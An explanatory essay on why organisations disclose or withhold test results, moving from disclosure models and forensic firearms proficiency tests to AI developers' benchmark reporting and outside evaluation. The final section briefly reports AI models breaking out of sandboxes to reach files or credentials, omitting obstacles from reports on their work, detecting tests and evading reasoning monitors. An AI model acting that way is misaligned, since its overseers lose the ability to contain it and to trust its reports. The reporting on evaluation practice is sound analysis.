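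Grossman's argument about disclosure applies only to claims that outsiders can easily check. He points out that a doctor can prove where he went to medical school, but cannot prove that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Some true claims also take too long to explain. A patient would need years of medical training to appreciate a doctor's contribution to research on ulcers. A laboratory's test score may have the same problem, since 19 correct answers out of 24 mean little to a customer who does not know how hard the questions were.

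Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can leave facts out but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The result assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

The same reasoning applies to a group of laboratories whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose that each has taken a test and knows its score, and that customers reward a laboratory according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes their score, customers expect 50. Every laboratory above 50 then gains by publishing, which leaves only those between 0 and 50 silent. Customers now expect 25 from a silent laboratory, so those above 25 publish too. This process, called unravelling, continues with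 cut-offs of 12.5, 6.25 and so on until only the very worst laboratories have nothing to gain by publishing.

A cost of publishing stops the process early. Call the cost *c*, measured in the same points as quality, and let *t* be the score at which a laboratory does equally well either way. If it publishes, it receives *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, customers put it with all the other silent laboratories, whose scores run evenly from 0 to *t* and average *t*/2. At the cut-off the two are equal:

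*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing takes 10 points off a laboratory's score, the cut-off is 20 and the lowest 20% stay silent. A laboratory scoring 30 publishes because it ends up with 20 points, rather than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A laboratory scoring 12 stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 2.

The cut-off also depends on how suspicious the audience is. Suppose half the customers are naive and treat any silent laboratory as average, at 50, while the others reason as before and expect *t*/2. Silence then earns half of 50 plus half of *t*/2, or 25 + *t*/4. With a cost of 10 points, the cut-off is where

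*t* − 10 = 25 + *t*/4.

Subtracting *t*/4 from both sides and adding 10 gives 3*t*/4 = 35, so *t* is about 47. Nearly half the laboratories now withhold their scores, compared with a fifth when every customer was suspicious. If publishing costs nothing, the equation becomes *t* = 25 + *t*/4 and the cut-off is about 33, so a third of laboratories would still withhold their scores.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

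Laboratory experiments suggest that many people are too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders shared good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

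Customers of a testing laboratory rarely get that kind of feedback. A detective who sends fingerprints to a laboratory with no published scores will probably never learn whether the laboratory has failed a test. But a game played by individuals may understate how suspicious a large employer with expert advisers would be.

Two studies of real markets that Jin reviews partly support the theory. Before US law required nutrition labels, many salad dressings had none, and all the companies that did disclose sold relatively healthy products, such as low-fat dressings. This fits the idea that better sellers disclose, but too many others did not for unravelling to have been complete. In Los Angeles County, inspectors graded restaurants on hygiene. Some municipalities required restaurants to display their grade cards, while others let them choose. Hygiene improved substantially under both rules, with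 little practical difference between them. A likely reason is that diners knew inspectors had graded every restaurant and could draw a conclusion from a missing card.

The HMOs are further from the prediction. About 70% of them did not publish through the free scheme. In the invented model with suspicious customers, publishing would have to cost 35 points out of 100 to keep that many from doing it. With half the customers naive, it would have to cost 27.5 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because the quality of real HMOs may not be spread evenly, but they seem far too high for a scheme with no fee.

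Jin drew four predictions from the simplest version of the theory. Sellers should disclose less when disclosure costs more, and more when customers will pay more for quality. They should also disclose more when customers are very uncertain about quality, since a good seller then has more to gain. The number of competitors should make no difference. Beliefs about quality were hard to measure, but participants in the free scheme tended to have lower costs and to serve richer areas, which fitted the first two predictions reasonably well.

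The prediction about competitors was wrong. An HMO with one more competitor was about 10% less likely to apply for accreditation. Counties with many HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant, and tended to get their first one early. But a smaller share of their HMOs applied in the end, and they were less likely to have every HMO apply. The pattern was similar in the free scheme, though the evidence for individual HMOs was weaker.

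Jin argues that HMOs used disclosure to stand out. The first HMO in a county to publish distinguishes itself from its rivals. Once several have published, another gains less by joining them and may do better by competing on price or location. Hotz, an economist at Duke University, and a co-author describe another way that competition can discourage disclosure. When customers know more about quality, they may switch more readily between firms, which forces prices down. Even a high-quality firm may then prefer not to publish, although publishing would be free.

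Jin's results are correlations. HMOs that were willing to publish may have preferred to move into counties with few rivals, which would produce the same pattern even if competition discouraged no one from publishing. The results do show that HMOs could decline to publish in a functioning market, and that good HMOs may have been among those that declined.

### When nobody can tell who took the test

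In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted his apples, but outsiders often do not know whether a laboratory has taken an optional test. The published version of *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that silent sellers "may simply have no information to disclose", so sellers with bad news can hide among those who have nothing to report.

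The preprint *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) belongs to a line of models, dating back to 1985, which assume that a seller who has no information cannot prove it. This assumption is realistic for optional tests, because a laboratory can prove that it took a test by showing a certificate, but would struggle to prove that it never took one.

An invented field of 1,000 laboratories shows how much this matters. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100. This time publishing is free and every customer is suspicious, but only 500 laboratories, chosen at random, have taken the test. The silent group contains the 500 untested laboratories, which average 50, and the tested laboratories below the cut-off *t*. There are 5*t* of those, and they average *t*/2. A laboratory at the cut-off does equally well either way, so *t* must equal the average quality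 of the whole silent group:

*t* = (500 × 50 + 5*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 5*t*).

The solution is about 41. Customers give that rating to every laboratory that doesn't disclose a result, including the 207 of the 500 tested laboratories that hide theirs. The rating is too low for most of the untested laboratories and too high for all of those hiding a result. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of uptake.

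| Took the test | Hide the result | Customers' rating of a silent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94 | 47 |
| 500 | 207 | 41 |
| 900 | 216 | 24 |
| 1,000 | almost none | close to 0 |

When 200 of the 1,000 laboratories have taken the test, a silent one loses only 3 points compared with an average laboratory, because most of the silent ones have nothing to hide. When 900 have taken it, a silent one loses 26. So even if every customer reasons perfectly, unravelling puts little pressure on laboratories when uptake is low, which is when a scheme's organisers most need it.

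Punishing those who hide results may not solve the problem. Dye studies a seller who has to pay the buyer damages, in proportion to the amount the buyer overpaid, if an investigator later finds that he withheld information. Suppose the seller gets $100 more by staying silent than by telling the truth, and has a 40% chance of being caught and having to repay that $100 as damages. His expected damages are $40, so he still gains $60 on average by staying silent.

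In Dye's model, raising the damages makes sellers disclose less often over a wide range of conditions. Buyers receive the damages, so they will pay more to a silent seller, and the higher price leads more sellers to stay silent. This effect may be weaker for laboratories, since few of their customers could expect such compensation. The model also assumes that the investigator never wrongly accuses a seller who had no information. A laboratory that hid a bad result would therefore risk a penalty that it could have avoided by never taking the test.

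## When is refusal a sound judgement about the test?

A manager may turn down a test because its score would show little about how good the laboratory is. The test may be too easy or unlike the laboratory's real work, or its marking may reward agreement with other laboratories instead of the right answer. Economic models of disclosure assume that the score does show how good a laboratory is, so in these models a laboratory that stays silent looks suspicious.

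### What an easy test can show

Suppose a good firearms examiner gets 1 in 1,000 easy comparisons wrong and 2 in 100 hard ones, while a poor examiner gets 1 in 100 easy ones wrong and 20 in 100 hard ones. (These figures are invented.) Each takes a kit of four comparisons and must get all four right to pass.

| Kit | Good examiner passes | Poor examiner passes |
|---|---|---|
| Four easy comparisons | 99.6% | 96.1% |
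| Four hard comparisons | 92.2% | 41.0% |

The poor examiner passes the easy kit about 24 times out of 25, so the manager learns almost nothing from a pass. The poor examiner fails the hard kit more often than not, but the good one also fails it about once in 13 attempts, so a single failure does not prove that someone is incompetent.

CTS firearms tests, with their usual error rates of 1% or less, resemble the easy kit. They routinely include a bullet from a plainly different type of gun, which Scurich and Albright liken to asking a professional driver what a red light means. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Facilitating Research on Laboratory Performance* (2016) also compares proficiency tests to driving tests, which keep hopeless drivers off the road without showing who could cope with an icy mountain pass. The commission's earlier draft, *Optimizing Human Performance in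 Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback* (2016), argued that an engineer learns little about the strength of chains from a study in which hardly any chain breaks, and that "a low rate of failure indicates an inadequate test".

High uptake of an easy test doesn't show that laboratories know how their examiners perform on difficult evidence. In 2020, 98% of US crime laboratories used declared tests, which shows only that nearly all of them check for basic competence. That check is worth doing, but a laboratory that skipped an easy optional test would lose very little information.

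### Why the market may favour easy tests

In August 2015 the president of CTS told the forensic commission that he had been under commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier. CTS's slides for the commission state that "easy tests are favored by the community" and link this to the high stakes of the results.

If two test kits satisfy the accreditation body equally well, a laboratory has good reason to buy the easier one. A bad result creates a risk in court and leads to an investigation, and ANAB, a US accreditation body, requires a laboratory to notify it within 30 days when an examiner does not reach the expected answer. A provider that sells only hard kits may therefore lose customers, and defendants, who would benefit from harder tests, don't buy the kits.

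Providers also risk their reputation when a test divides examiners. According to the CTS slides, people in the field have come to see disagreement as a sign of bad test design, even when the samples are faithful copies of the original. A provider can avoid this criticism by choosing comparisons that nearly everyone will agree on, but those tend to be easy.

Some customers want harder tests. Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) reports in its *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024) that people often complain that proficiency tests are not challenging enough to judge ability. It is unclear how many customers asked for easier tests or whether CTS ever lost business over difficulty. The president's statement is still good evidence of pressure for easier tests, because he had little to gain by admitting it.

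### The 2023 firearms test

CTS designed its 2023 bullet test (23-5262) in response to the complaints about easy tests, and it turned out harder than the company intended. None of the four questioned bullets came from the suspect's gun, a CZ 75 pistol. Three came from a second CZ pistol, whose rifling (the spiral grooves inside the barrel) had the same general dimensions as the suspect's. The fourth came from a Desert Eagle, which has a different kind of rifling.

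CTS received results from 280 participants. They nearly all excluded the Desert Eagle bullet, but their 840 answers on the other three were much worse:

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (a false identification) | 161 | 19.2% |
| No (correct) | 272 | 32.4% |
| Inconclusive | 407 | 48.5% |

Sixty-one participants, or 22%, made at least one false identification.

The error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. It is 19% if they count as acceptable, and 37% if they are left out, since 161 of the 433 definite answers were wrong. (Scurich and Albright put this second figure at 35%.) It is 68% if they count as mistakes, on the grounds that each bullet either did or did not come from the suspect's gun.

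CTS counted inconclusive answers as acceptable. It usually scores by consensus, treating the most common answer as correct, and "inconclusive" was the most common answer on all three bullets. Three laboratories had tried the kit in advance, and eight of their nine answers on these bullets were also inconclusive. Another reason to accept them was practical: some laboratories do not allow examiners to rule out a gun when the general features of the rifling agree, so their examiners could not have answered "no".

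Consensus scoring shows whether a laboratory's examiners agree with everyone else's. If most examiners make the same mistake, it is marked as correct, and an examiner who notices a subtle difference that the others missed can lose marks. That did not happen in 2023, because CTS accepted "no" as well. But a laboratory that wants to know how often its examiners are right could reasonably decline a test that is marked only by consensus.

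Marking every inconclusive answer as wrong would also be unfair, because some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to reach a sound conclusion. Neuman and colleagues, who run Houston's blind firearms tests, compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit in toxicology, the level below which an instrument cannot reliably find a drug. But with half the answers inconclusive, it is hard to tell whether examiners were sensibly cautious or missed differences they should have seen.

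### Whether to blame the examiners or the test

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiners' professional body, set up a committee to find out what had gone wrong. AFTE's *Report of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners* (2024) found no evidence that CTS had mixed up the bullets and concluded that the examiners had made real errors, for several reasons.

Some examiners relied on something other than the marks on the bullets. One spent 32 hours on the comparisons over 45 days and planned to answer "inconclusive". Three days before the deadline, the laboratory wrote into its quality manual that ANAB regards inconclusive test results as unexpected and wants to hear about them. The examiner took this to mean that only a definite answer would pass, and chose a match because it seemed closer. The colleague who checked the work was also hesitant, but had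 read the new passage the same way and agreed.

The committee also surveyed participants and received 119 usable replies, 15 of them from people who had made false identifications. Thirteen of the 15 had wrongly matched the first questioned bullet to the suspect's gun, and five of those had assumed that the kit must contain a match. Other examiners appear to have treated a lack of clear differences as agreement. The bullets had few marks, so a handful of coincidentally similar lines could look significant.

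Scurich and Albright praise the investigation but argue that it concentrates on examiners' failings and neglects the design of the test and the habits of laboratories. Part of their case comes from AFTE's own findings about the kits. One committee member bought two kits and judged that only one had bullets marked well enough for definite conclusions. The committee also measured the bullets in ten kits with an instrument that scores similarity from 0 to 1. In one kit, the three bullets from the second CZ scored between 0.45 and 0.51 against each other. In another, the equivalent bullets scored only 0.28 to 0.31. Scurich and Albright conclude that the participants did not all take the same test, so pooling their answers makes little sense. That objection also weakens the 19% figure, which they do not present as the error rate in real cases.

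They also criticise how laboratories check conclusions. Of the 15 survey respondents who made false identifications, 11 said that a colleague checks their conclusions on proficiency tests. In the two cases that AFTE describes in most detail, the second examiner knew what the first had concluded. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first's conclusion. The study could not establish who was right, but it suggests that many ordinary checks are not independent.

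The test also differed from casework, though not always by being harder. One participant pointed out that in a real case they would have fired more bullets from the suspect's gun. But the expectation of a match can be even stronger in casework, where police may tell the examiner to match the bullets to a particular gun. One of the laboratories that tried the kit in advance called it the hardest it had ever received, but also closer to real work. There is no good evidence on how difficult real comparisons usually are, so it is hard to show either that this kit was unrealistic or that CTS's usual kits are realistic. Researchers have raised similar doubts about face-matching tests and AI benchmarks.

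### What would justify refusing

A laboratory had good reason not to treat its score on this test as a measure of accuracy, because the score depended partly on which kit it received. But it could not have refused the kit for that reason, since the differences between kits became known only after the deadline.

The test was also useful despite its flaws. It exposed a confusing quality manual, checks that let errors through, and examiners who believed they had to guess. Any of these could lead to a false match in a real case. A laboratory could find these faults simply by comparing its answers with the truth and asking its staff how they had reached them, even without a fair comparison with other laboratories. A manager who refuses a test because it cannot produce a reliable error rate may therefore lose a good way to find faults.

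The complaint that tests are too easy is more convincing from a laboratory that seeks out harder ones, as Houston does when it makes its own blind cases. A laboratory that dismisses the usual kits as trivial but also avoids difficult ones is probably worried about failing. The commission's 2016 draft warned that examiners may hesitate to take very hard tests if lawyers can use the results to attack their routine work, and it urged judges to be careful about admitting such results. An examiner who is wrong on 20% of the hardest comparisons may be wrong on a far smaller share of ordinary ones, and a jury might not appreciate the difference. This is a fair reason to want rules about how courts use the scores, but it is not a flaw in the test.

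### What voluntary participation does to the results

A well-made test can still give a misleading picture of a field if people choose whether to take it. Suppose researchers invite 400 examiners, 100 finish the test, and 5 of those fail. The failure rate among those who finished is 5%. If the other 300 would all have passed, the rate for everyone invited would be 5 out of 400, or about 1%. If they would all have failed, it would be 305 out of 400, or about 76%. Neither extreme is likely, but the test results alone cannot rule them out.

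A narrower range requires an assumption about the missing people. If they would have failed twice as often as the finishers, 30 of the 300 would have failed, and the overall rate would be just under 9%. Testing more volunteers does not narrow the range. If the researchers invited 4,000 people and 1,000 finished, it would still run from about 1% to 76%.

The 2023 firearms test gives an idea of how different the missing people can be. Participants had to decide whether to release their results to ANAB or A2LA, two US accreditation bodies, before they knew the right answers. AFTE obtained the results for three groups:

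| Participants | Number | Made a false identification |
|---|---|---|
| Released results to ANAB or A2LA | 191 | 8.4% |
| Accredited, but did not release results to either body | 38 | 34.2% |
| Accreditation unknown | 50 | 64.0% |

Someone who saw only the results sent to the two accreditation bodies would conclude that about 8% of participants had made a false identification, when the figure for all participants was 22%. The comparison is rough because CTS sorted the second and third groups by looking laboratories up on the internet, and some of the second group answer to other accreditation bodies. AFTE also suggests that laboratories may have held back results because trainees had taken the test for practice. The rate also differed by location, with false identifications made by 9.2% of US participants and 51.2% of those elsewhere.

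Even the figure of 22% covers only people who returned answers, so none of these rates would include an examiner who found the bullets baffling and never replied. Some participants suggested that the committee compare the number of results with the number of kits sold, but AFTE's report gives only the number of results.

AFTE argues that the large differences between groups make it wrong to use 22%, or any other overall figure from this test, as the error rate for the discipline. That is reasonable, but it also means that a low error rate among carefully selected examiners should not be used as the rate for the whole discipline.

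### Who takes part in black-box studies

US courts have often accepted low error rates for forensic examiners from studies of volunteers. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that, to their knowledge, every black-box study up to then had relied on volunteers, usually recruited through professional organisations' e-mail lists. Judges are nevertheless told that the results apply to examiners in general.

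Some studies narrow the group further. The FBI/Ames study, a large firearms study in which 173 examiners completed the first round, accepted only fully qualified examiners who belonged to AFTE and worked in an accredited public laboratory in the United States or its territories. Many examiners who testify work privately, and Khan and Carriquiry know of no court that has required an expert witness to be a member of AFTE. They looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that about 63% were AFTE members and 65% worked for a public employer, but only 38% met both conditions. The 60 were not a representative sample, since the database contains a disproportionate number of federal cases, but they do show that the study's rules would have excluded many people who give evidence.

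Khan and Carriquiry suspected that these rules lowered the error rate, partly because foreign examiners had made more errors in a study of palm prints. In the later 2023 firearms test, participants abroad and those of unknown accreditation also made many more false identifications.

A few volunteers can also have a large effect on the result. In a more recent study by NIST and the research organisation Noblis, 49 volunteer examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons, and two of them made more than half of the false identifications. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), written mostly by firearms examiners, warns readers not to assume that the 49 represent the profession. Nobody knows how common such error-prone examiners are among those who don't volunteer.

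Blind testing removes some of this uncertainty. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) contrasts examiners who volunteer for black-box studies with those in Houston, who receive disguised tests without volunteering. But Houston's management chose to start the programme, so its results may not represent other laboratories.

### Missing answers in black-box studies

Volunteers do not always finish. Khan and Carriquiry distinguish participants who answer none of their comparisons (unit non-response) from those who answer only some (item non-response). When they wrote, only two black-box studies, neither of them about firearms, had released enough information to calculate how many answers were missing for both false matches and missed matches. Outsiders therefore could not fully calculate the completion rate in most firearms studies.

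In one of those two studies, 328 examiners were supposed to compare items from different sources, which can produce a false match. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, only 185 of them answered any of these comparisons, so 44% answered none. The 185 answered 2,560 of their 4,070 comparisons and left the other 37% unanswered. If the remaining 143 examiners were also assigned an average of 22 comparisons each, the published error rate would rest on about 35% of the planned comparisons.

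Missing answers do little harm if they are a random selection, but they bias the result if weak examiners leave out more. Suppose one examiner answers all 20 comparisons and makes one mistake, while another answers only five and also makes one. Together they have made two mistakes in 25 answers, or 8%. If the second examiner had answered all 20 with the same accuracy, the two would have made five mistakes in 40 answers, or 12.5%. Khan and Carriquiry found evidence in real data that examiners who made a disproportionate number of errors also tended to leave out more answers. Their simulations suggest that ignoring missing answers could make error rates look far too low.

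Inconclusive answers cause a similar problem, because researchers almost always count them as correct. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) found that published error rates are substantially lower than "failure rates" that account for inconclusive answers, although the difference varies widely between studies.

Critics disagree with the FBI about how much the studies can prove. The FBI Laboratory has told a court that they show a very low rate of false positives among qualified examiners. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), written by statisticians, argues that every study it reviewed is too flawed to establish that firearms examination is valid, and concludes that the field's error rates are unknown. Those rates could still be low. Study conditions can also make examiners look worse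 than they are in practice. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* explains that participants in the FBI/Ames study had to work without their laboratory's quality checks and could not discuss their conclusions with colleagues. Those checks might catch some errors in real cases, although they missed several in the 2023 test.

An examiner who has read this criticism could reasonably doubt that joining another study of volunteers is worth several days' work. But researchers need reluctant examiners to take part to get a better estimate, and each one who declines for this reason makes the next study less representative.

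## Which outside tests do AI developers take and report?

Researchers studying the accuracy of firearms examiners have to rely on examiners who volunteer. AI models are easier to test in one respect, because anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model without asking its developer. But outsiders cannot test a model before its release, or see how a company trained and monitored it, unless the company gives them access. AI developers therefore decide separately which published tests to report and which outside evaluators to admit.

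### Shared tests in late 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows which results the developers of seven leading models had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety or responsible AI. The capability tests include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). The second list includes BBQ, which looks for social bias, SimpleQA, which tests factual accuracy, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Counting the ticks in the two tables gives these totals:

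| Model | Capability tests reported, of 9 | Safety and responsibility tests reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two of the five results in the second group, and four of the seven models had none. GPT-5.2's only result there was for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported, so a buyer could compare at most two of the seven models on at most one safety test.

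An empty cell means that the Index shows no public result, though the company may still have run a test. Stanford HAI points out that the leading companies test for safety internally but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. Those companies are like the laboratories in the invented scheme that finished the test but did not report their results.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the count. The capability list is largely made up of tests already popular with developers, which partly guarantees a high count. A company that reported five safety tests missing from the Index's list would get no ticks for them. But the gap is so wide that the choice of tests probably does not explain all of it. One of the nine safety tests, MakeMePay, is in OpenAI's own public collection, and the table shows no result on it for OpenAI's model.

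An earlier review found a similar imbalance. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) went through the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 commonly used benchmarks. All five companies had used MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Only three of the 23 mainly tested safety or truthfulness. Each of those had been used by only two companies, and Meta and Google had used none of them.

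Outsiders could produce many of the test results that developers don't report, but they mostly haven't. According to Stanford HAI, the best-known public evaluators, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, devote the vast majority of their testing to skills like reasoning, coding and mathematics.

### Reporting for newer models

The newest models in the Index tables date from late 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the tests as well as the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long. (Fable is the same model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards.) Its 40-page capabilities chapter covers about 35 named evaluations, many of them outside tests. The chapters on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, safeguards and alignment together take up about 125 pages.

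Those 125 pages include some shared safety tests, such as BBQ, MASK (an honesty test), and an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. But Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card and designed many of the safety ones. Of the nine safety tests in the Index, only BBQ appears in the card's table of contents. A count based on the Index's list could therefore record only one test for all of this work.

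A test written by outsiders is not always run by them. When Anthropic runs BBQ on its own model, the questions come from outside, but Anthropic scores the answers and decides whether to publish the results. A crime laboratory would be in the same position if it bought a proficiency test that came with the answer key.

Anthropic's later release of Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 followed a similar pattern. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists their launch scores on shared capability tests beside rivals' scores. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. The list even includes a test of business tasks on which Google's model came first.

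The most prominent safety result included no comparison with other developers' models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The published rates cover only Anthropic's models, so customers cannot tell from this result how Mythos 5.2 compares with a model from OpenAI or Google.

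OpenAI's reporting is similar. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on outside tests of professional and legal work. The safety results are in a separate system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on his blog thezvi. Compared with OpenAI's own earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested, and was better, in some tests, at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

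Both companies publish safety results that make their products look worse, which doesn't fit the idea that they simply hide bad news. But these results are mostly from tests that no rival has reported, so readers can't use them to rank a company below its competitors, as they could with a poor score on a shared test.

Companies can share private tests if they choose to. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's models. The tests covered jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), hallucination and scheming, among other things. The results allowed comparisons that neither company's system card could contain, but only between two developers and for models already released.

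Even scores from the same test can be hard to compare. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a special harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 62.7% with the organiser's standard harness. Both scores are genuine, but only the second can be fairly compared with a rival's score on the standard harness.

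Developers also use different settings for different kinds of test. In an August 2026 update to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests with the model's reasoning at the lowest setting, which covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest, to show the most the model can do. The safety scores therefore do not describe the model at its most capable.

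The imbalance that the Index found has therefore continued at Anthropic and OpenAI, although both publish a lot about safety. The late-2025 table is still the best guide to Google, xAI and DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer it covers. It cannot show whether Gemini 4 or the latest Grok and Chinese models came with more results on shared safety tests.

### What sixteen companies promised

The companies in the Index tables were under no general obligation to report on those 18 tests, but some had promised more broadly to report publicly on the capabilities and safety of their models. This was one of eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the companies kept these commitments.

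The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 combinations of company and indicator. Two of them independently scored every combination, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Their scores agreed in 363 cases (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 out of 30, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, met the fewest, with four.

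All 16 companies had reported on capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Between 4 and 13 must have reported safety evaluations, because the paper lists every indicator that at least 14 companies met and every one that three or fewer met, and this indicator is on neither list. OpenAI was one of them, since the paper also lists the five indicators that OpenAI missed and this is not among them.

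For most of the commitments, a lack of public evidence proves little, because a company could, for example, protect its models from theft without describing how. But the companies had also promised to report publicly, so a company that published no safety evaluations had not kept that part of its promise. The researchers may have missed some documents, however. They note that companies often take pages down or bury them deep in their websites.

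Some of the 16 companies largely do not develop models, so they may have had little to test. The indicator also covered safety evaluations in general, so a company could meet it with tests it had designed and run itself. Fewer companies may therefore have reported results on outside tests than the study counted as reporting on safety.

### AILuminate

AILuminate, a test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, gives AI models a safety grade that customers can compare across companies. The test consists of prompts on about a dozen kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Automated evaluators decide whether each answer is acceptable. The model then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based mainly on how often its answers are unacceptable compared with those of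 a set of reference models.

Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned safety grades of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested became less safe when testers added jailbreak attempts. A developer that quoted only the ordinary-use grade would be telling the truth but leaving out how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

A developer can submit its own model to AILuminate but, as with any public benchmark, a grade does not show whether the developer submitted the model. A grade is therefore poor evidence of a developer's willingness to be tested, though it is good evidence about the model. To measure uptake, MLCommons would have to publish which developers asked for a grade and which of them then kept it private.

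### Testing before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. Several companies have allowed such tests for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named as outside assessors the British and American government safety institutes and three independent organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. It added that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings to include.

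OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes external tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them, and to protect against blind spots. Whether the tests can do this depends on how much the testers can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

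Most third-party assessments rely only on public information and products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a company does share confidential information, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

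While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it in the system card. The incident is evidence that outside tests find problems and that a company will sometimes report them, but readers learned of it only because Anthropic chose to include it.

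### METR staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much wider access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

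Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company tries to share such details when they are important enough, after an internal check. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

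METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, and it can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thought a deletion was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was deleted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

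According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, as had OpenAI, because both companies worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is the only organisation with this level of access, and Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

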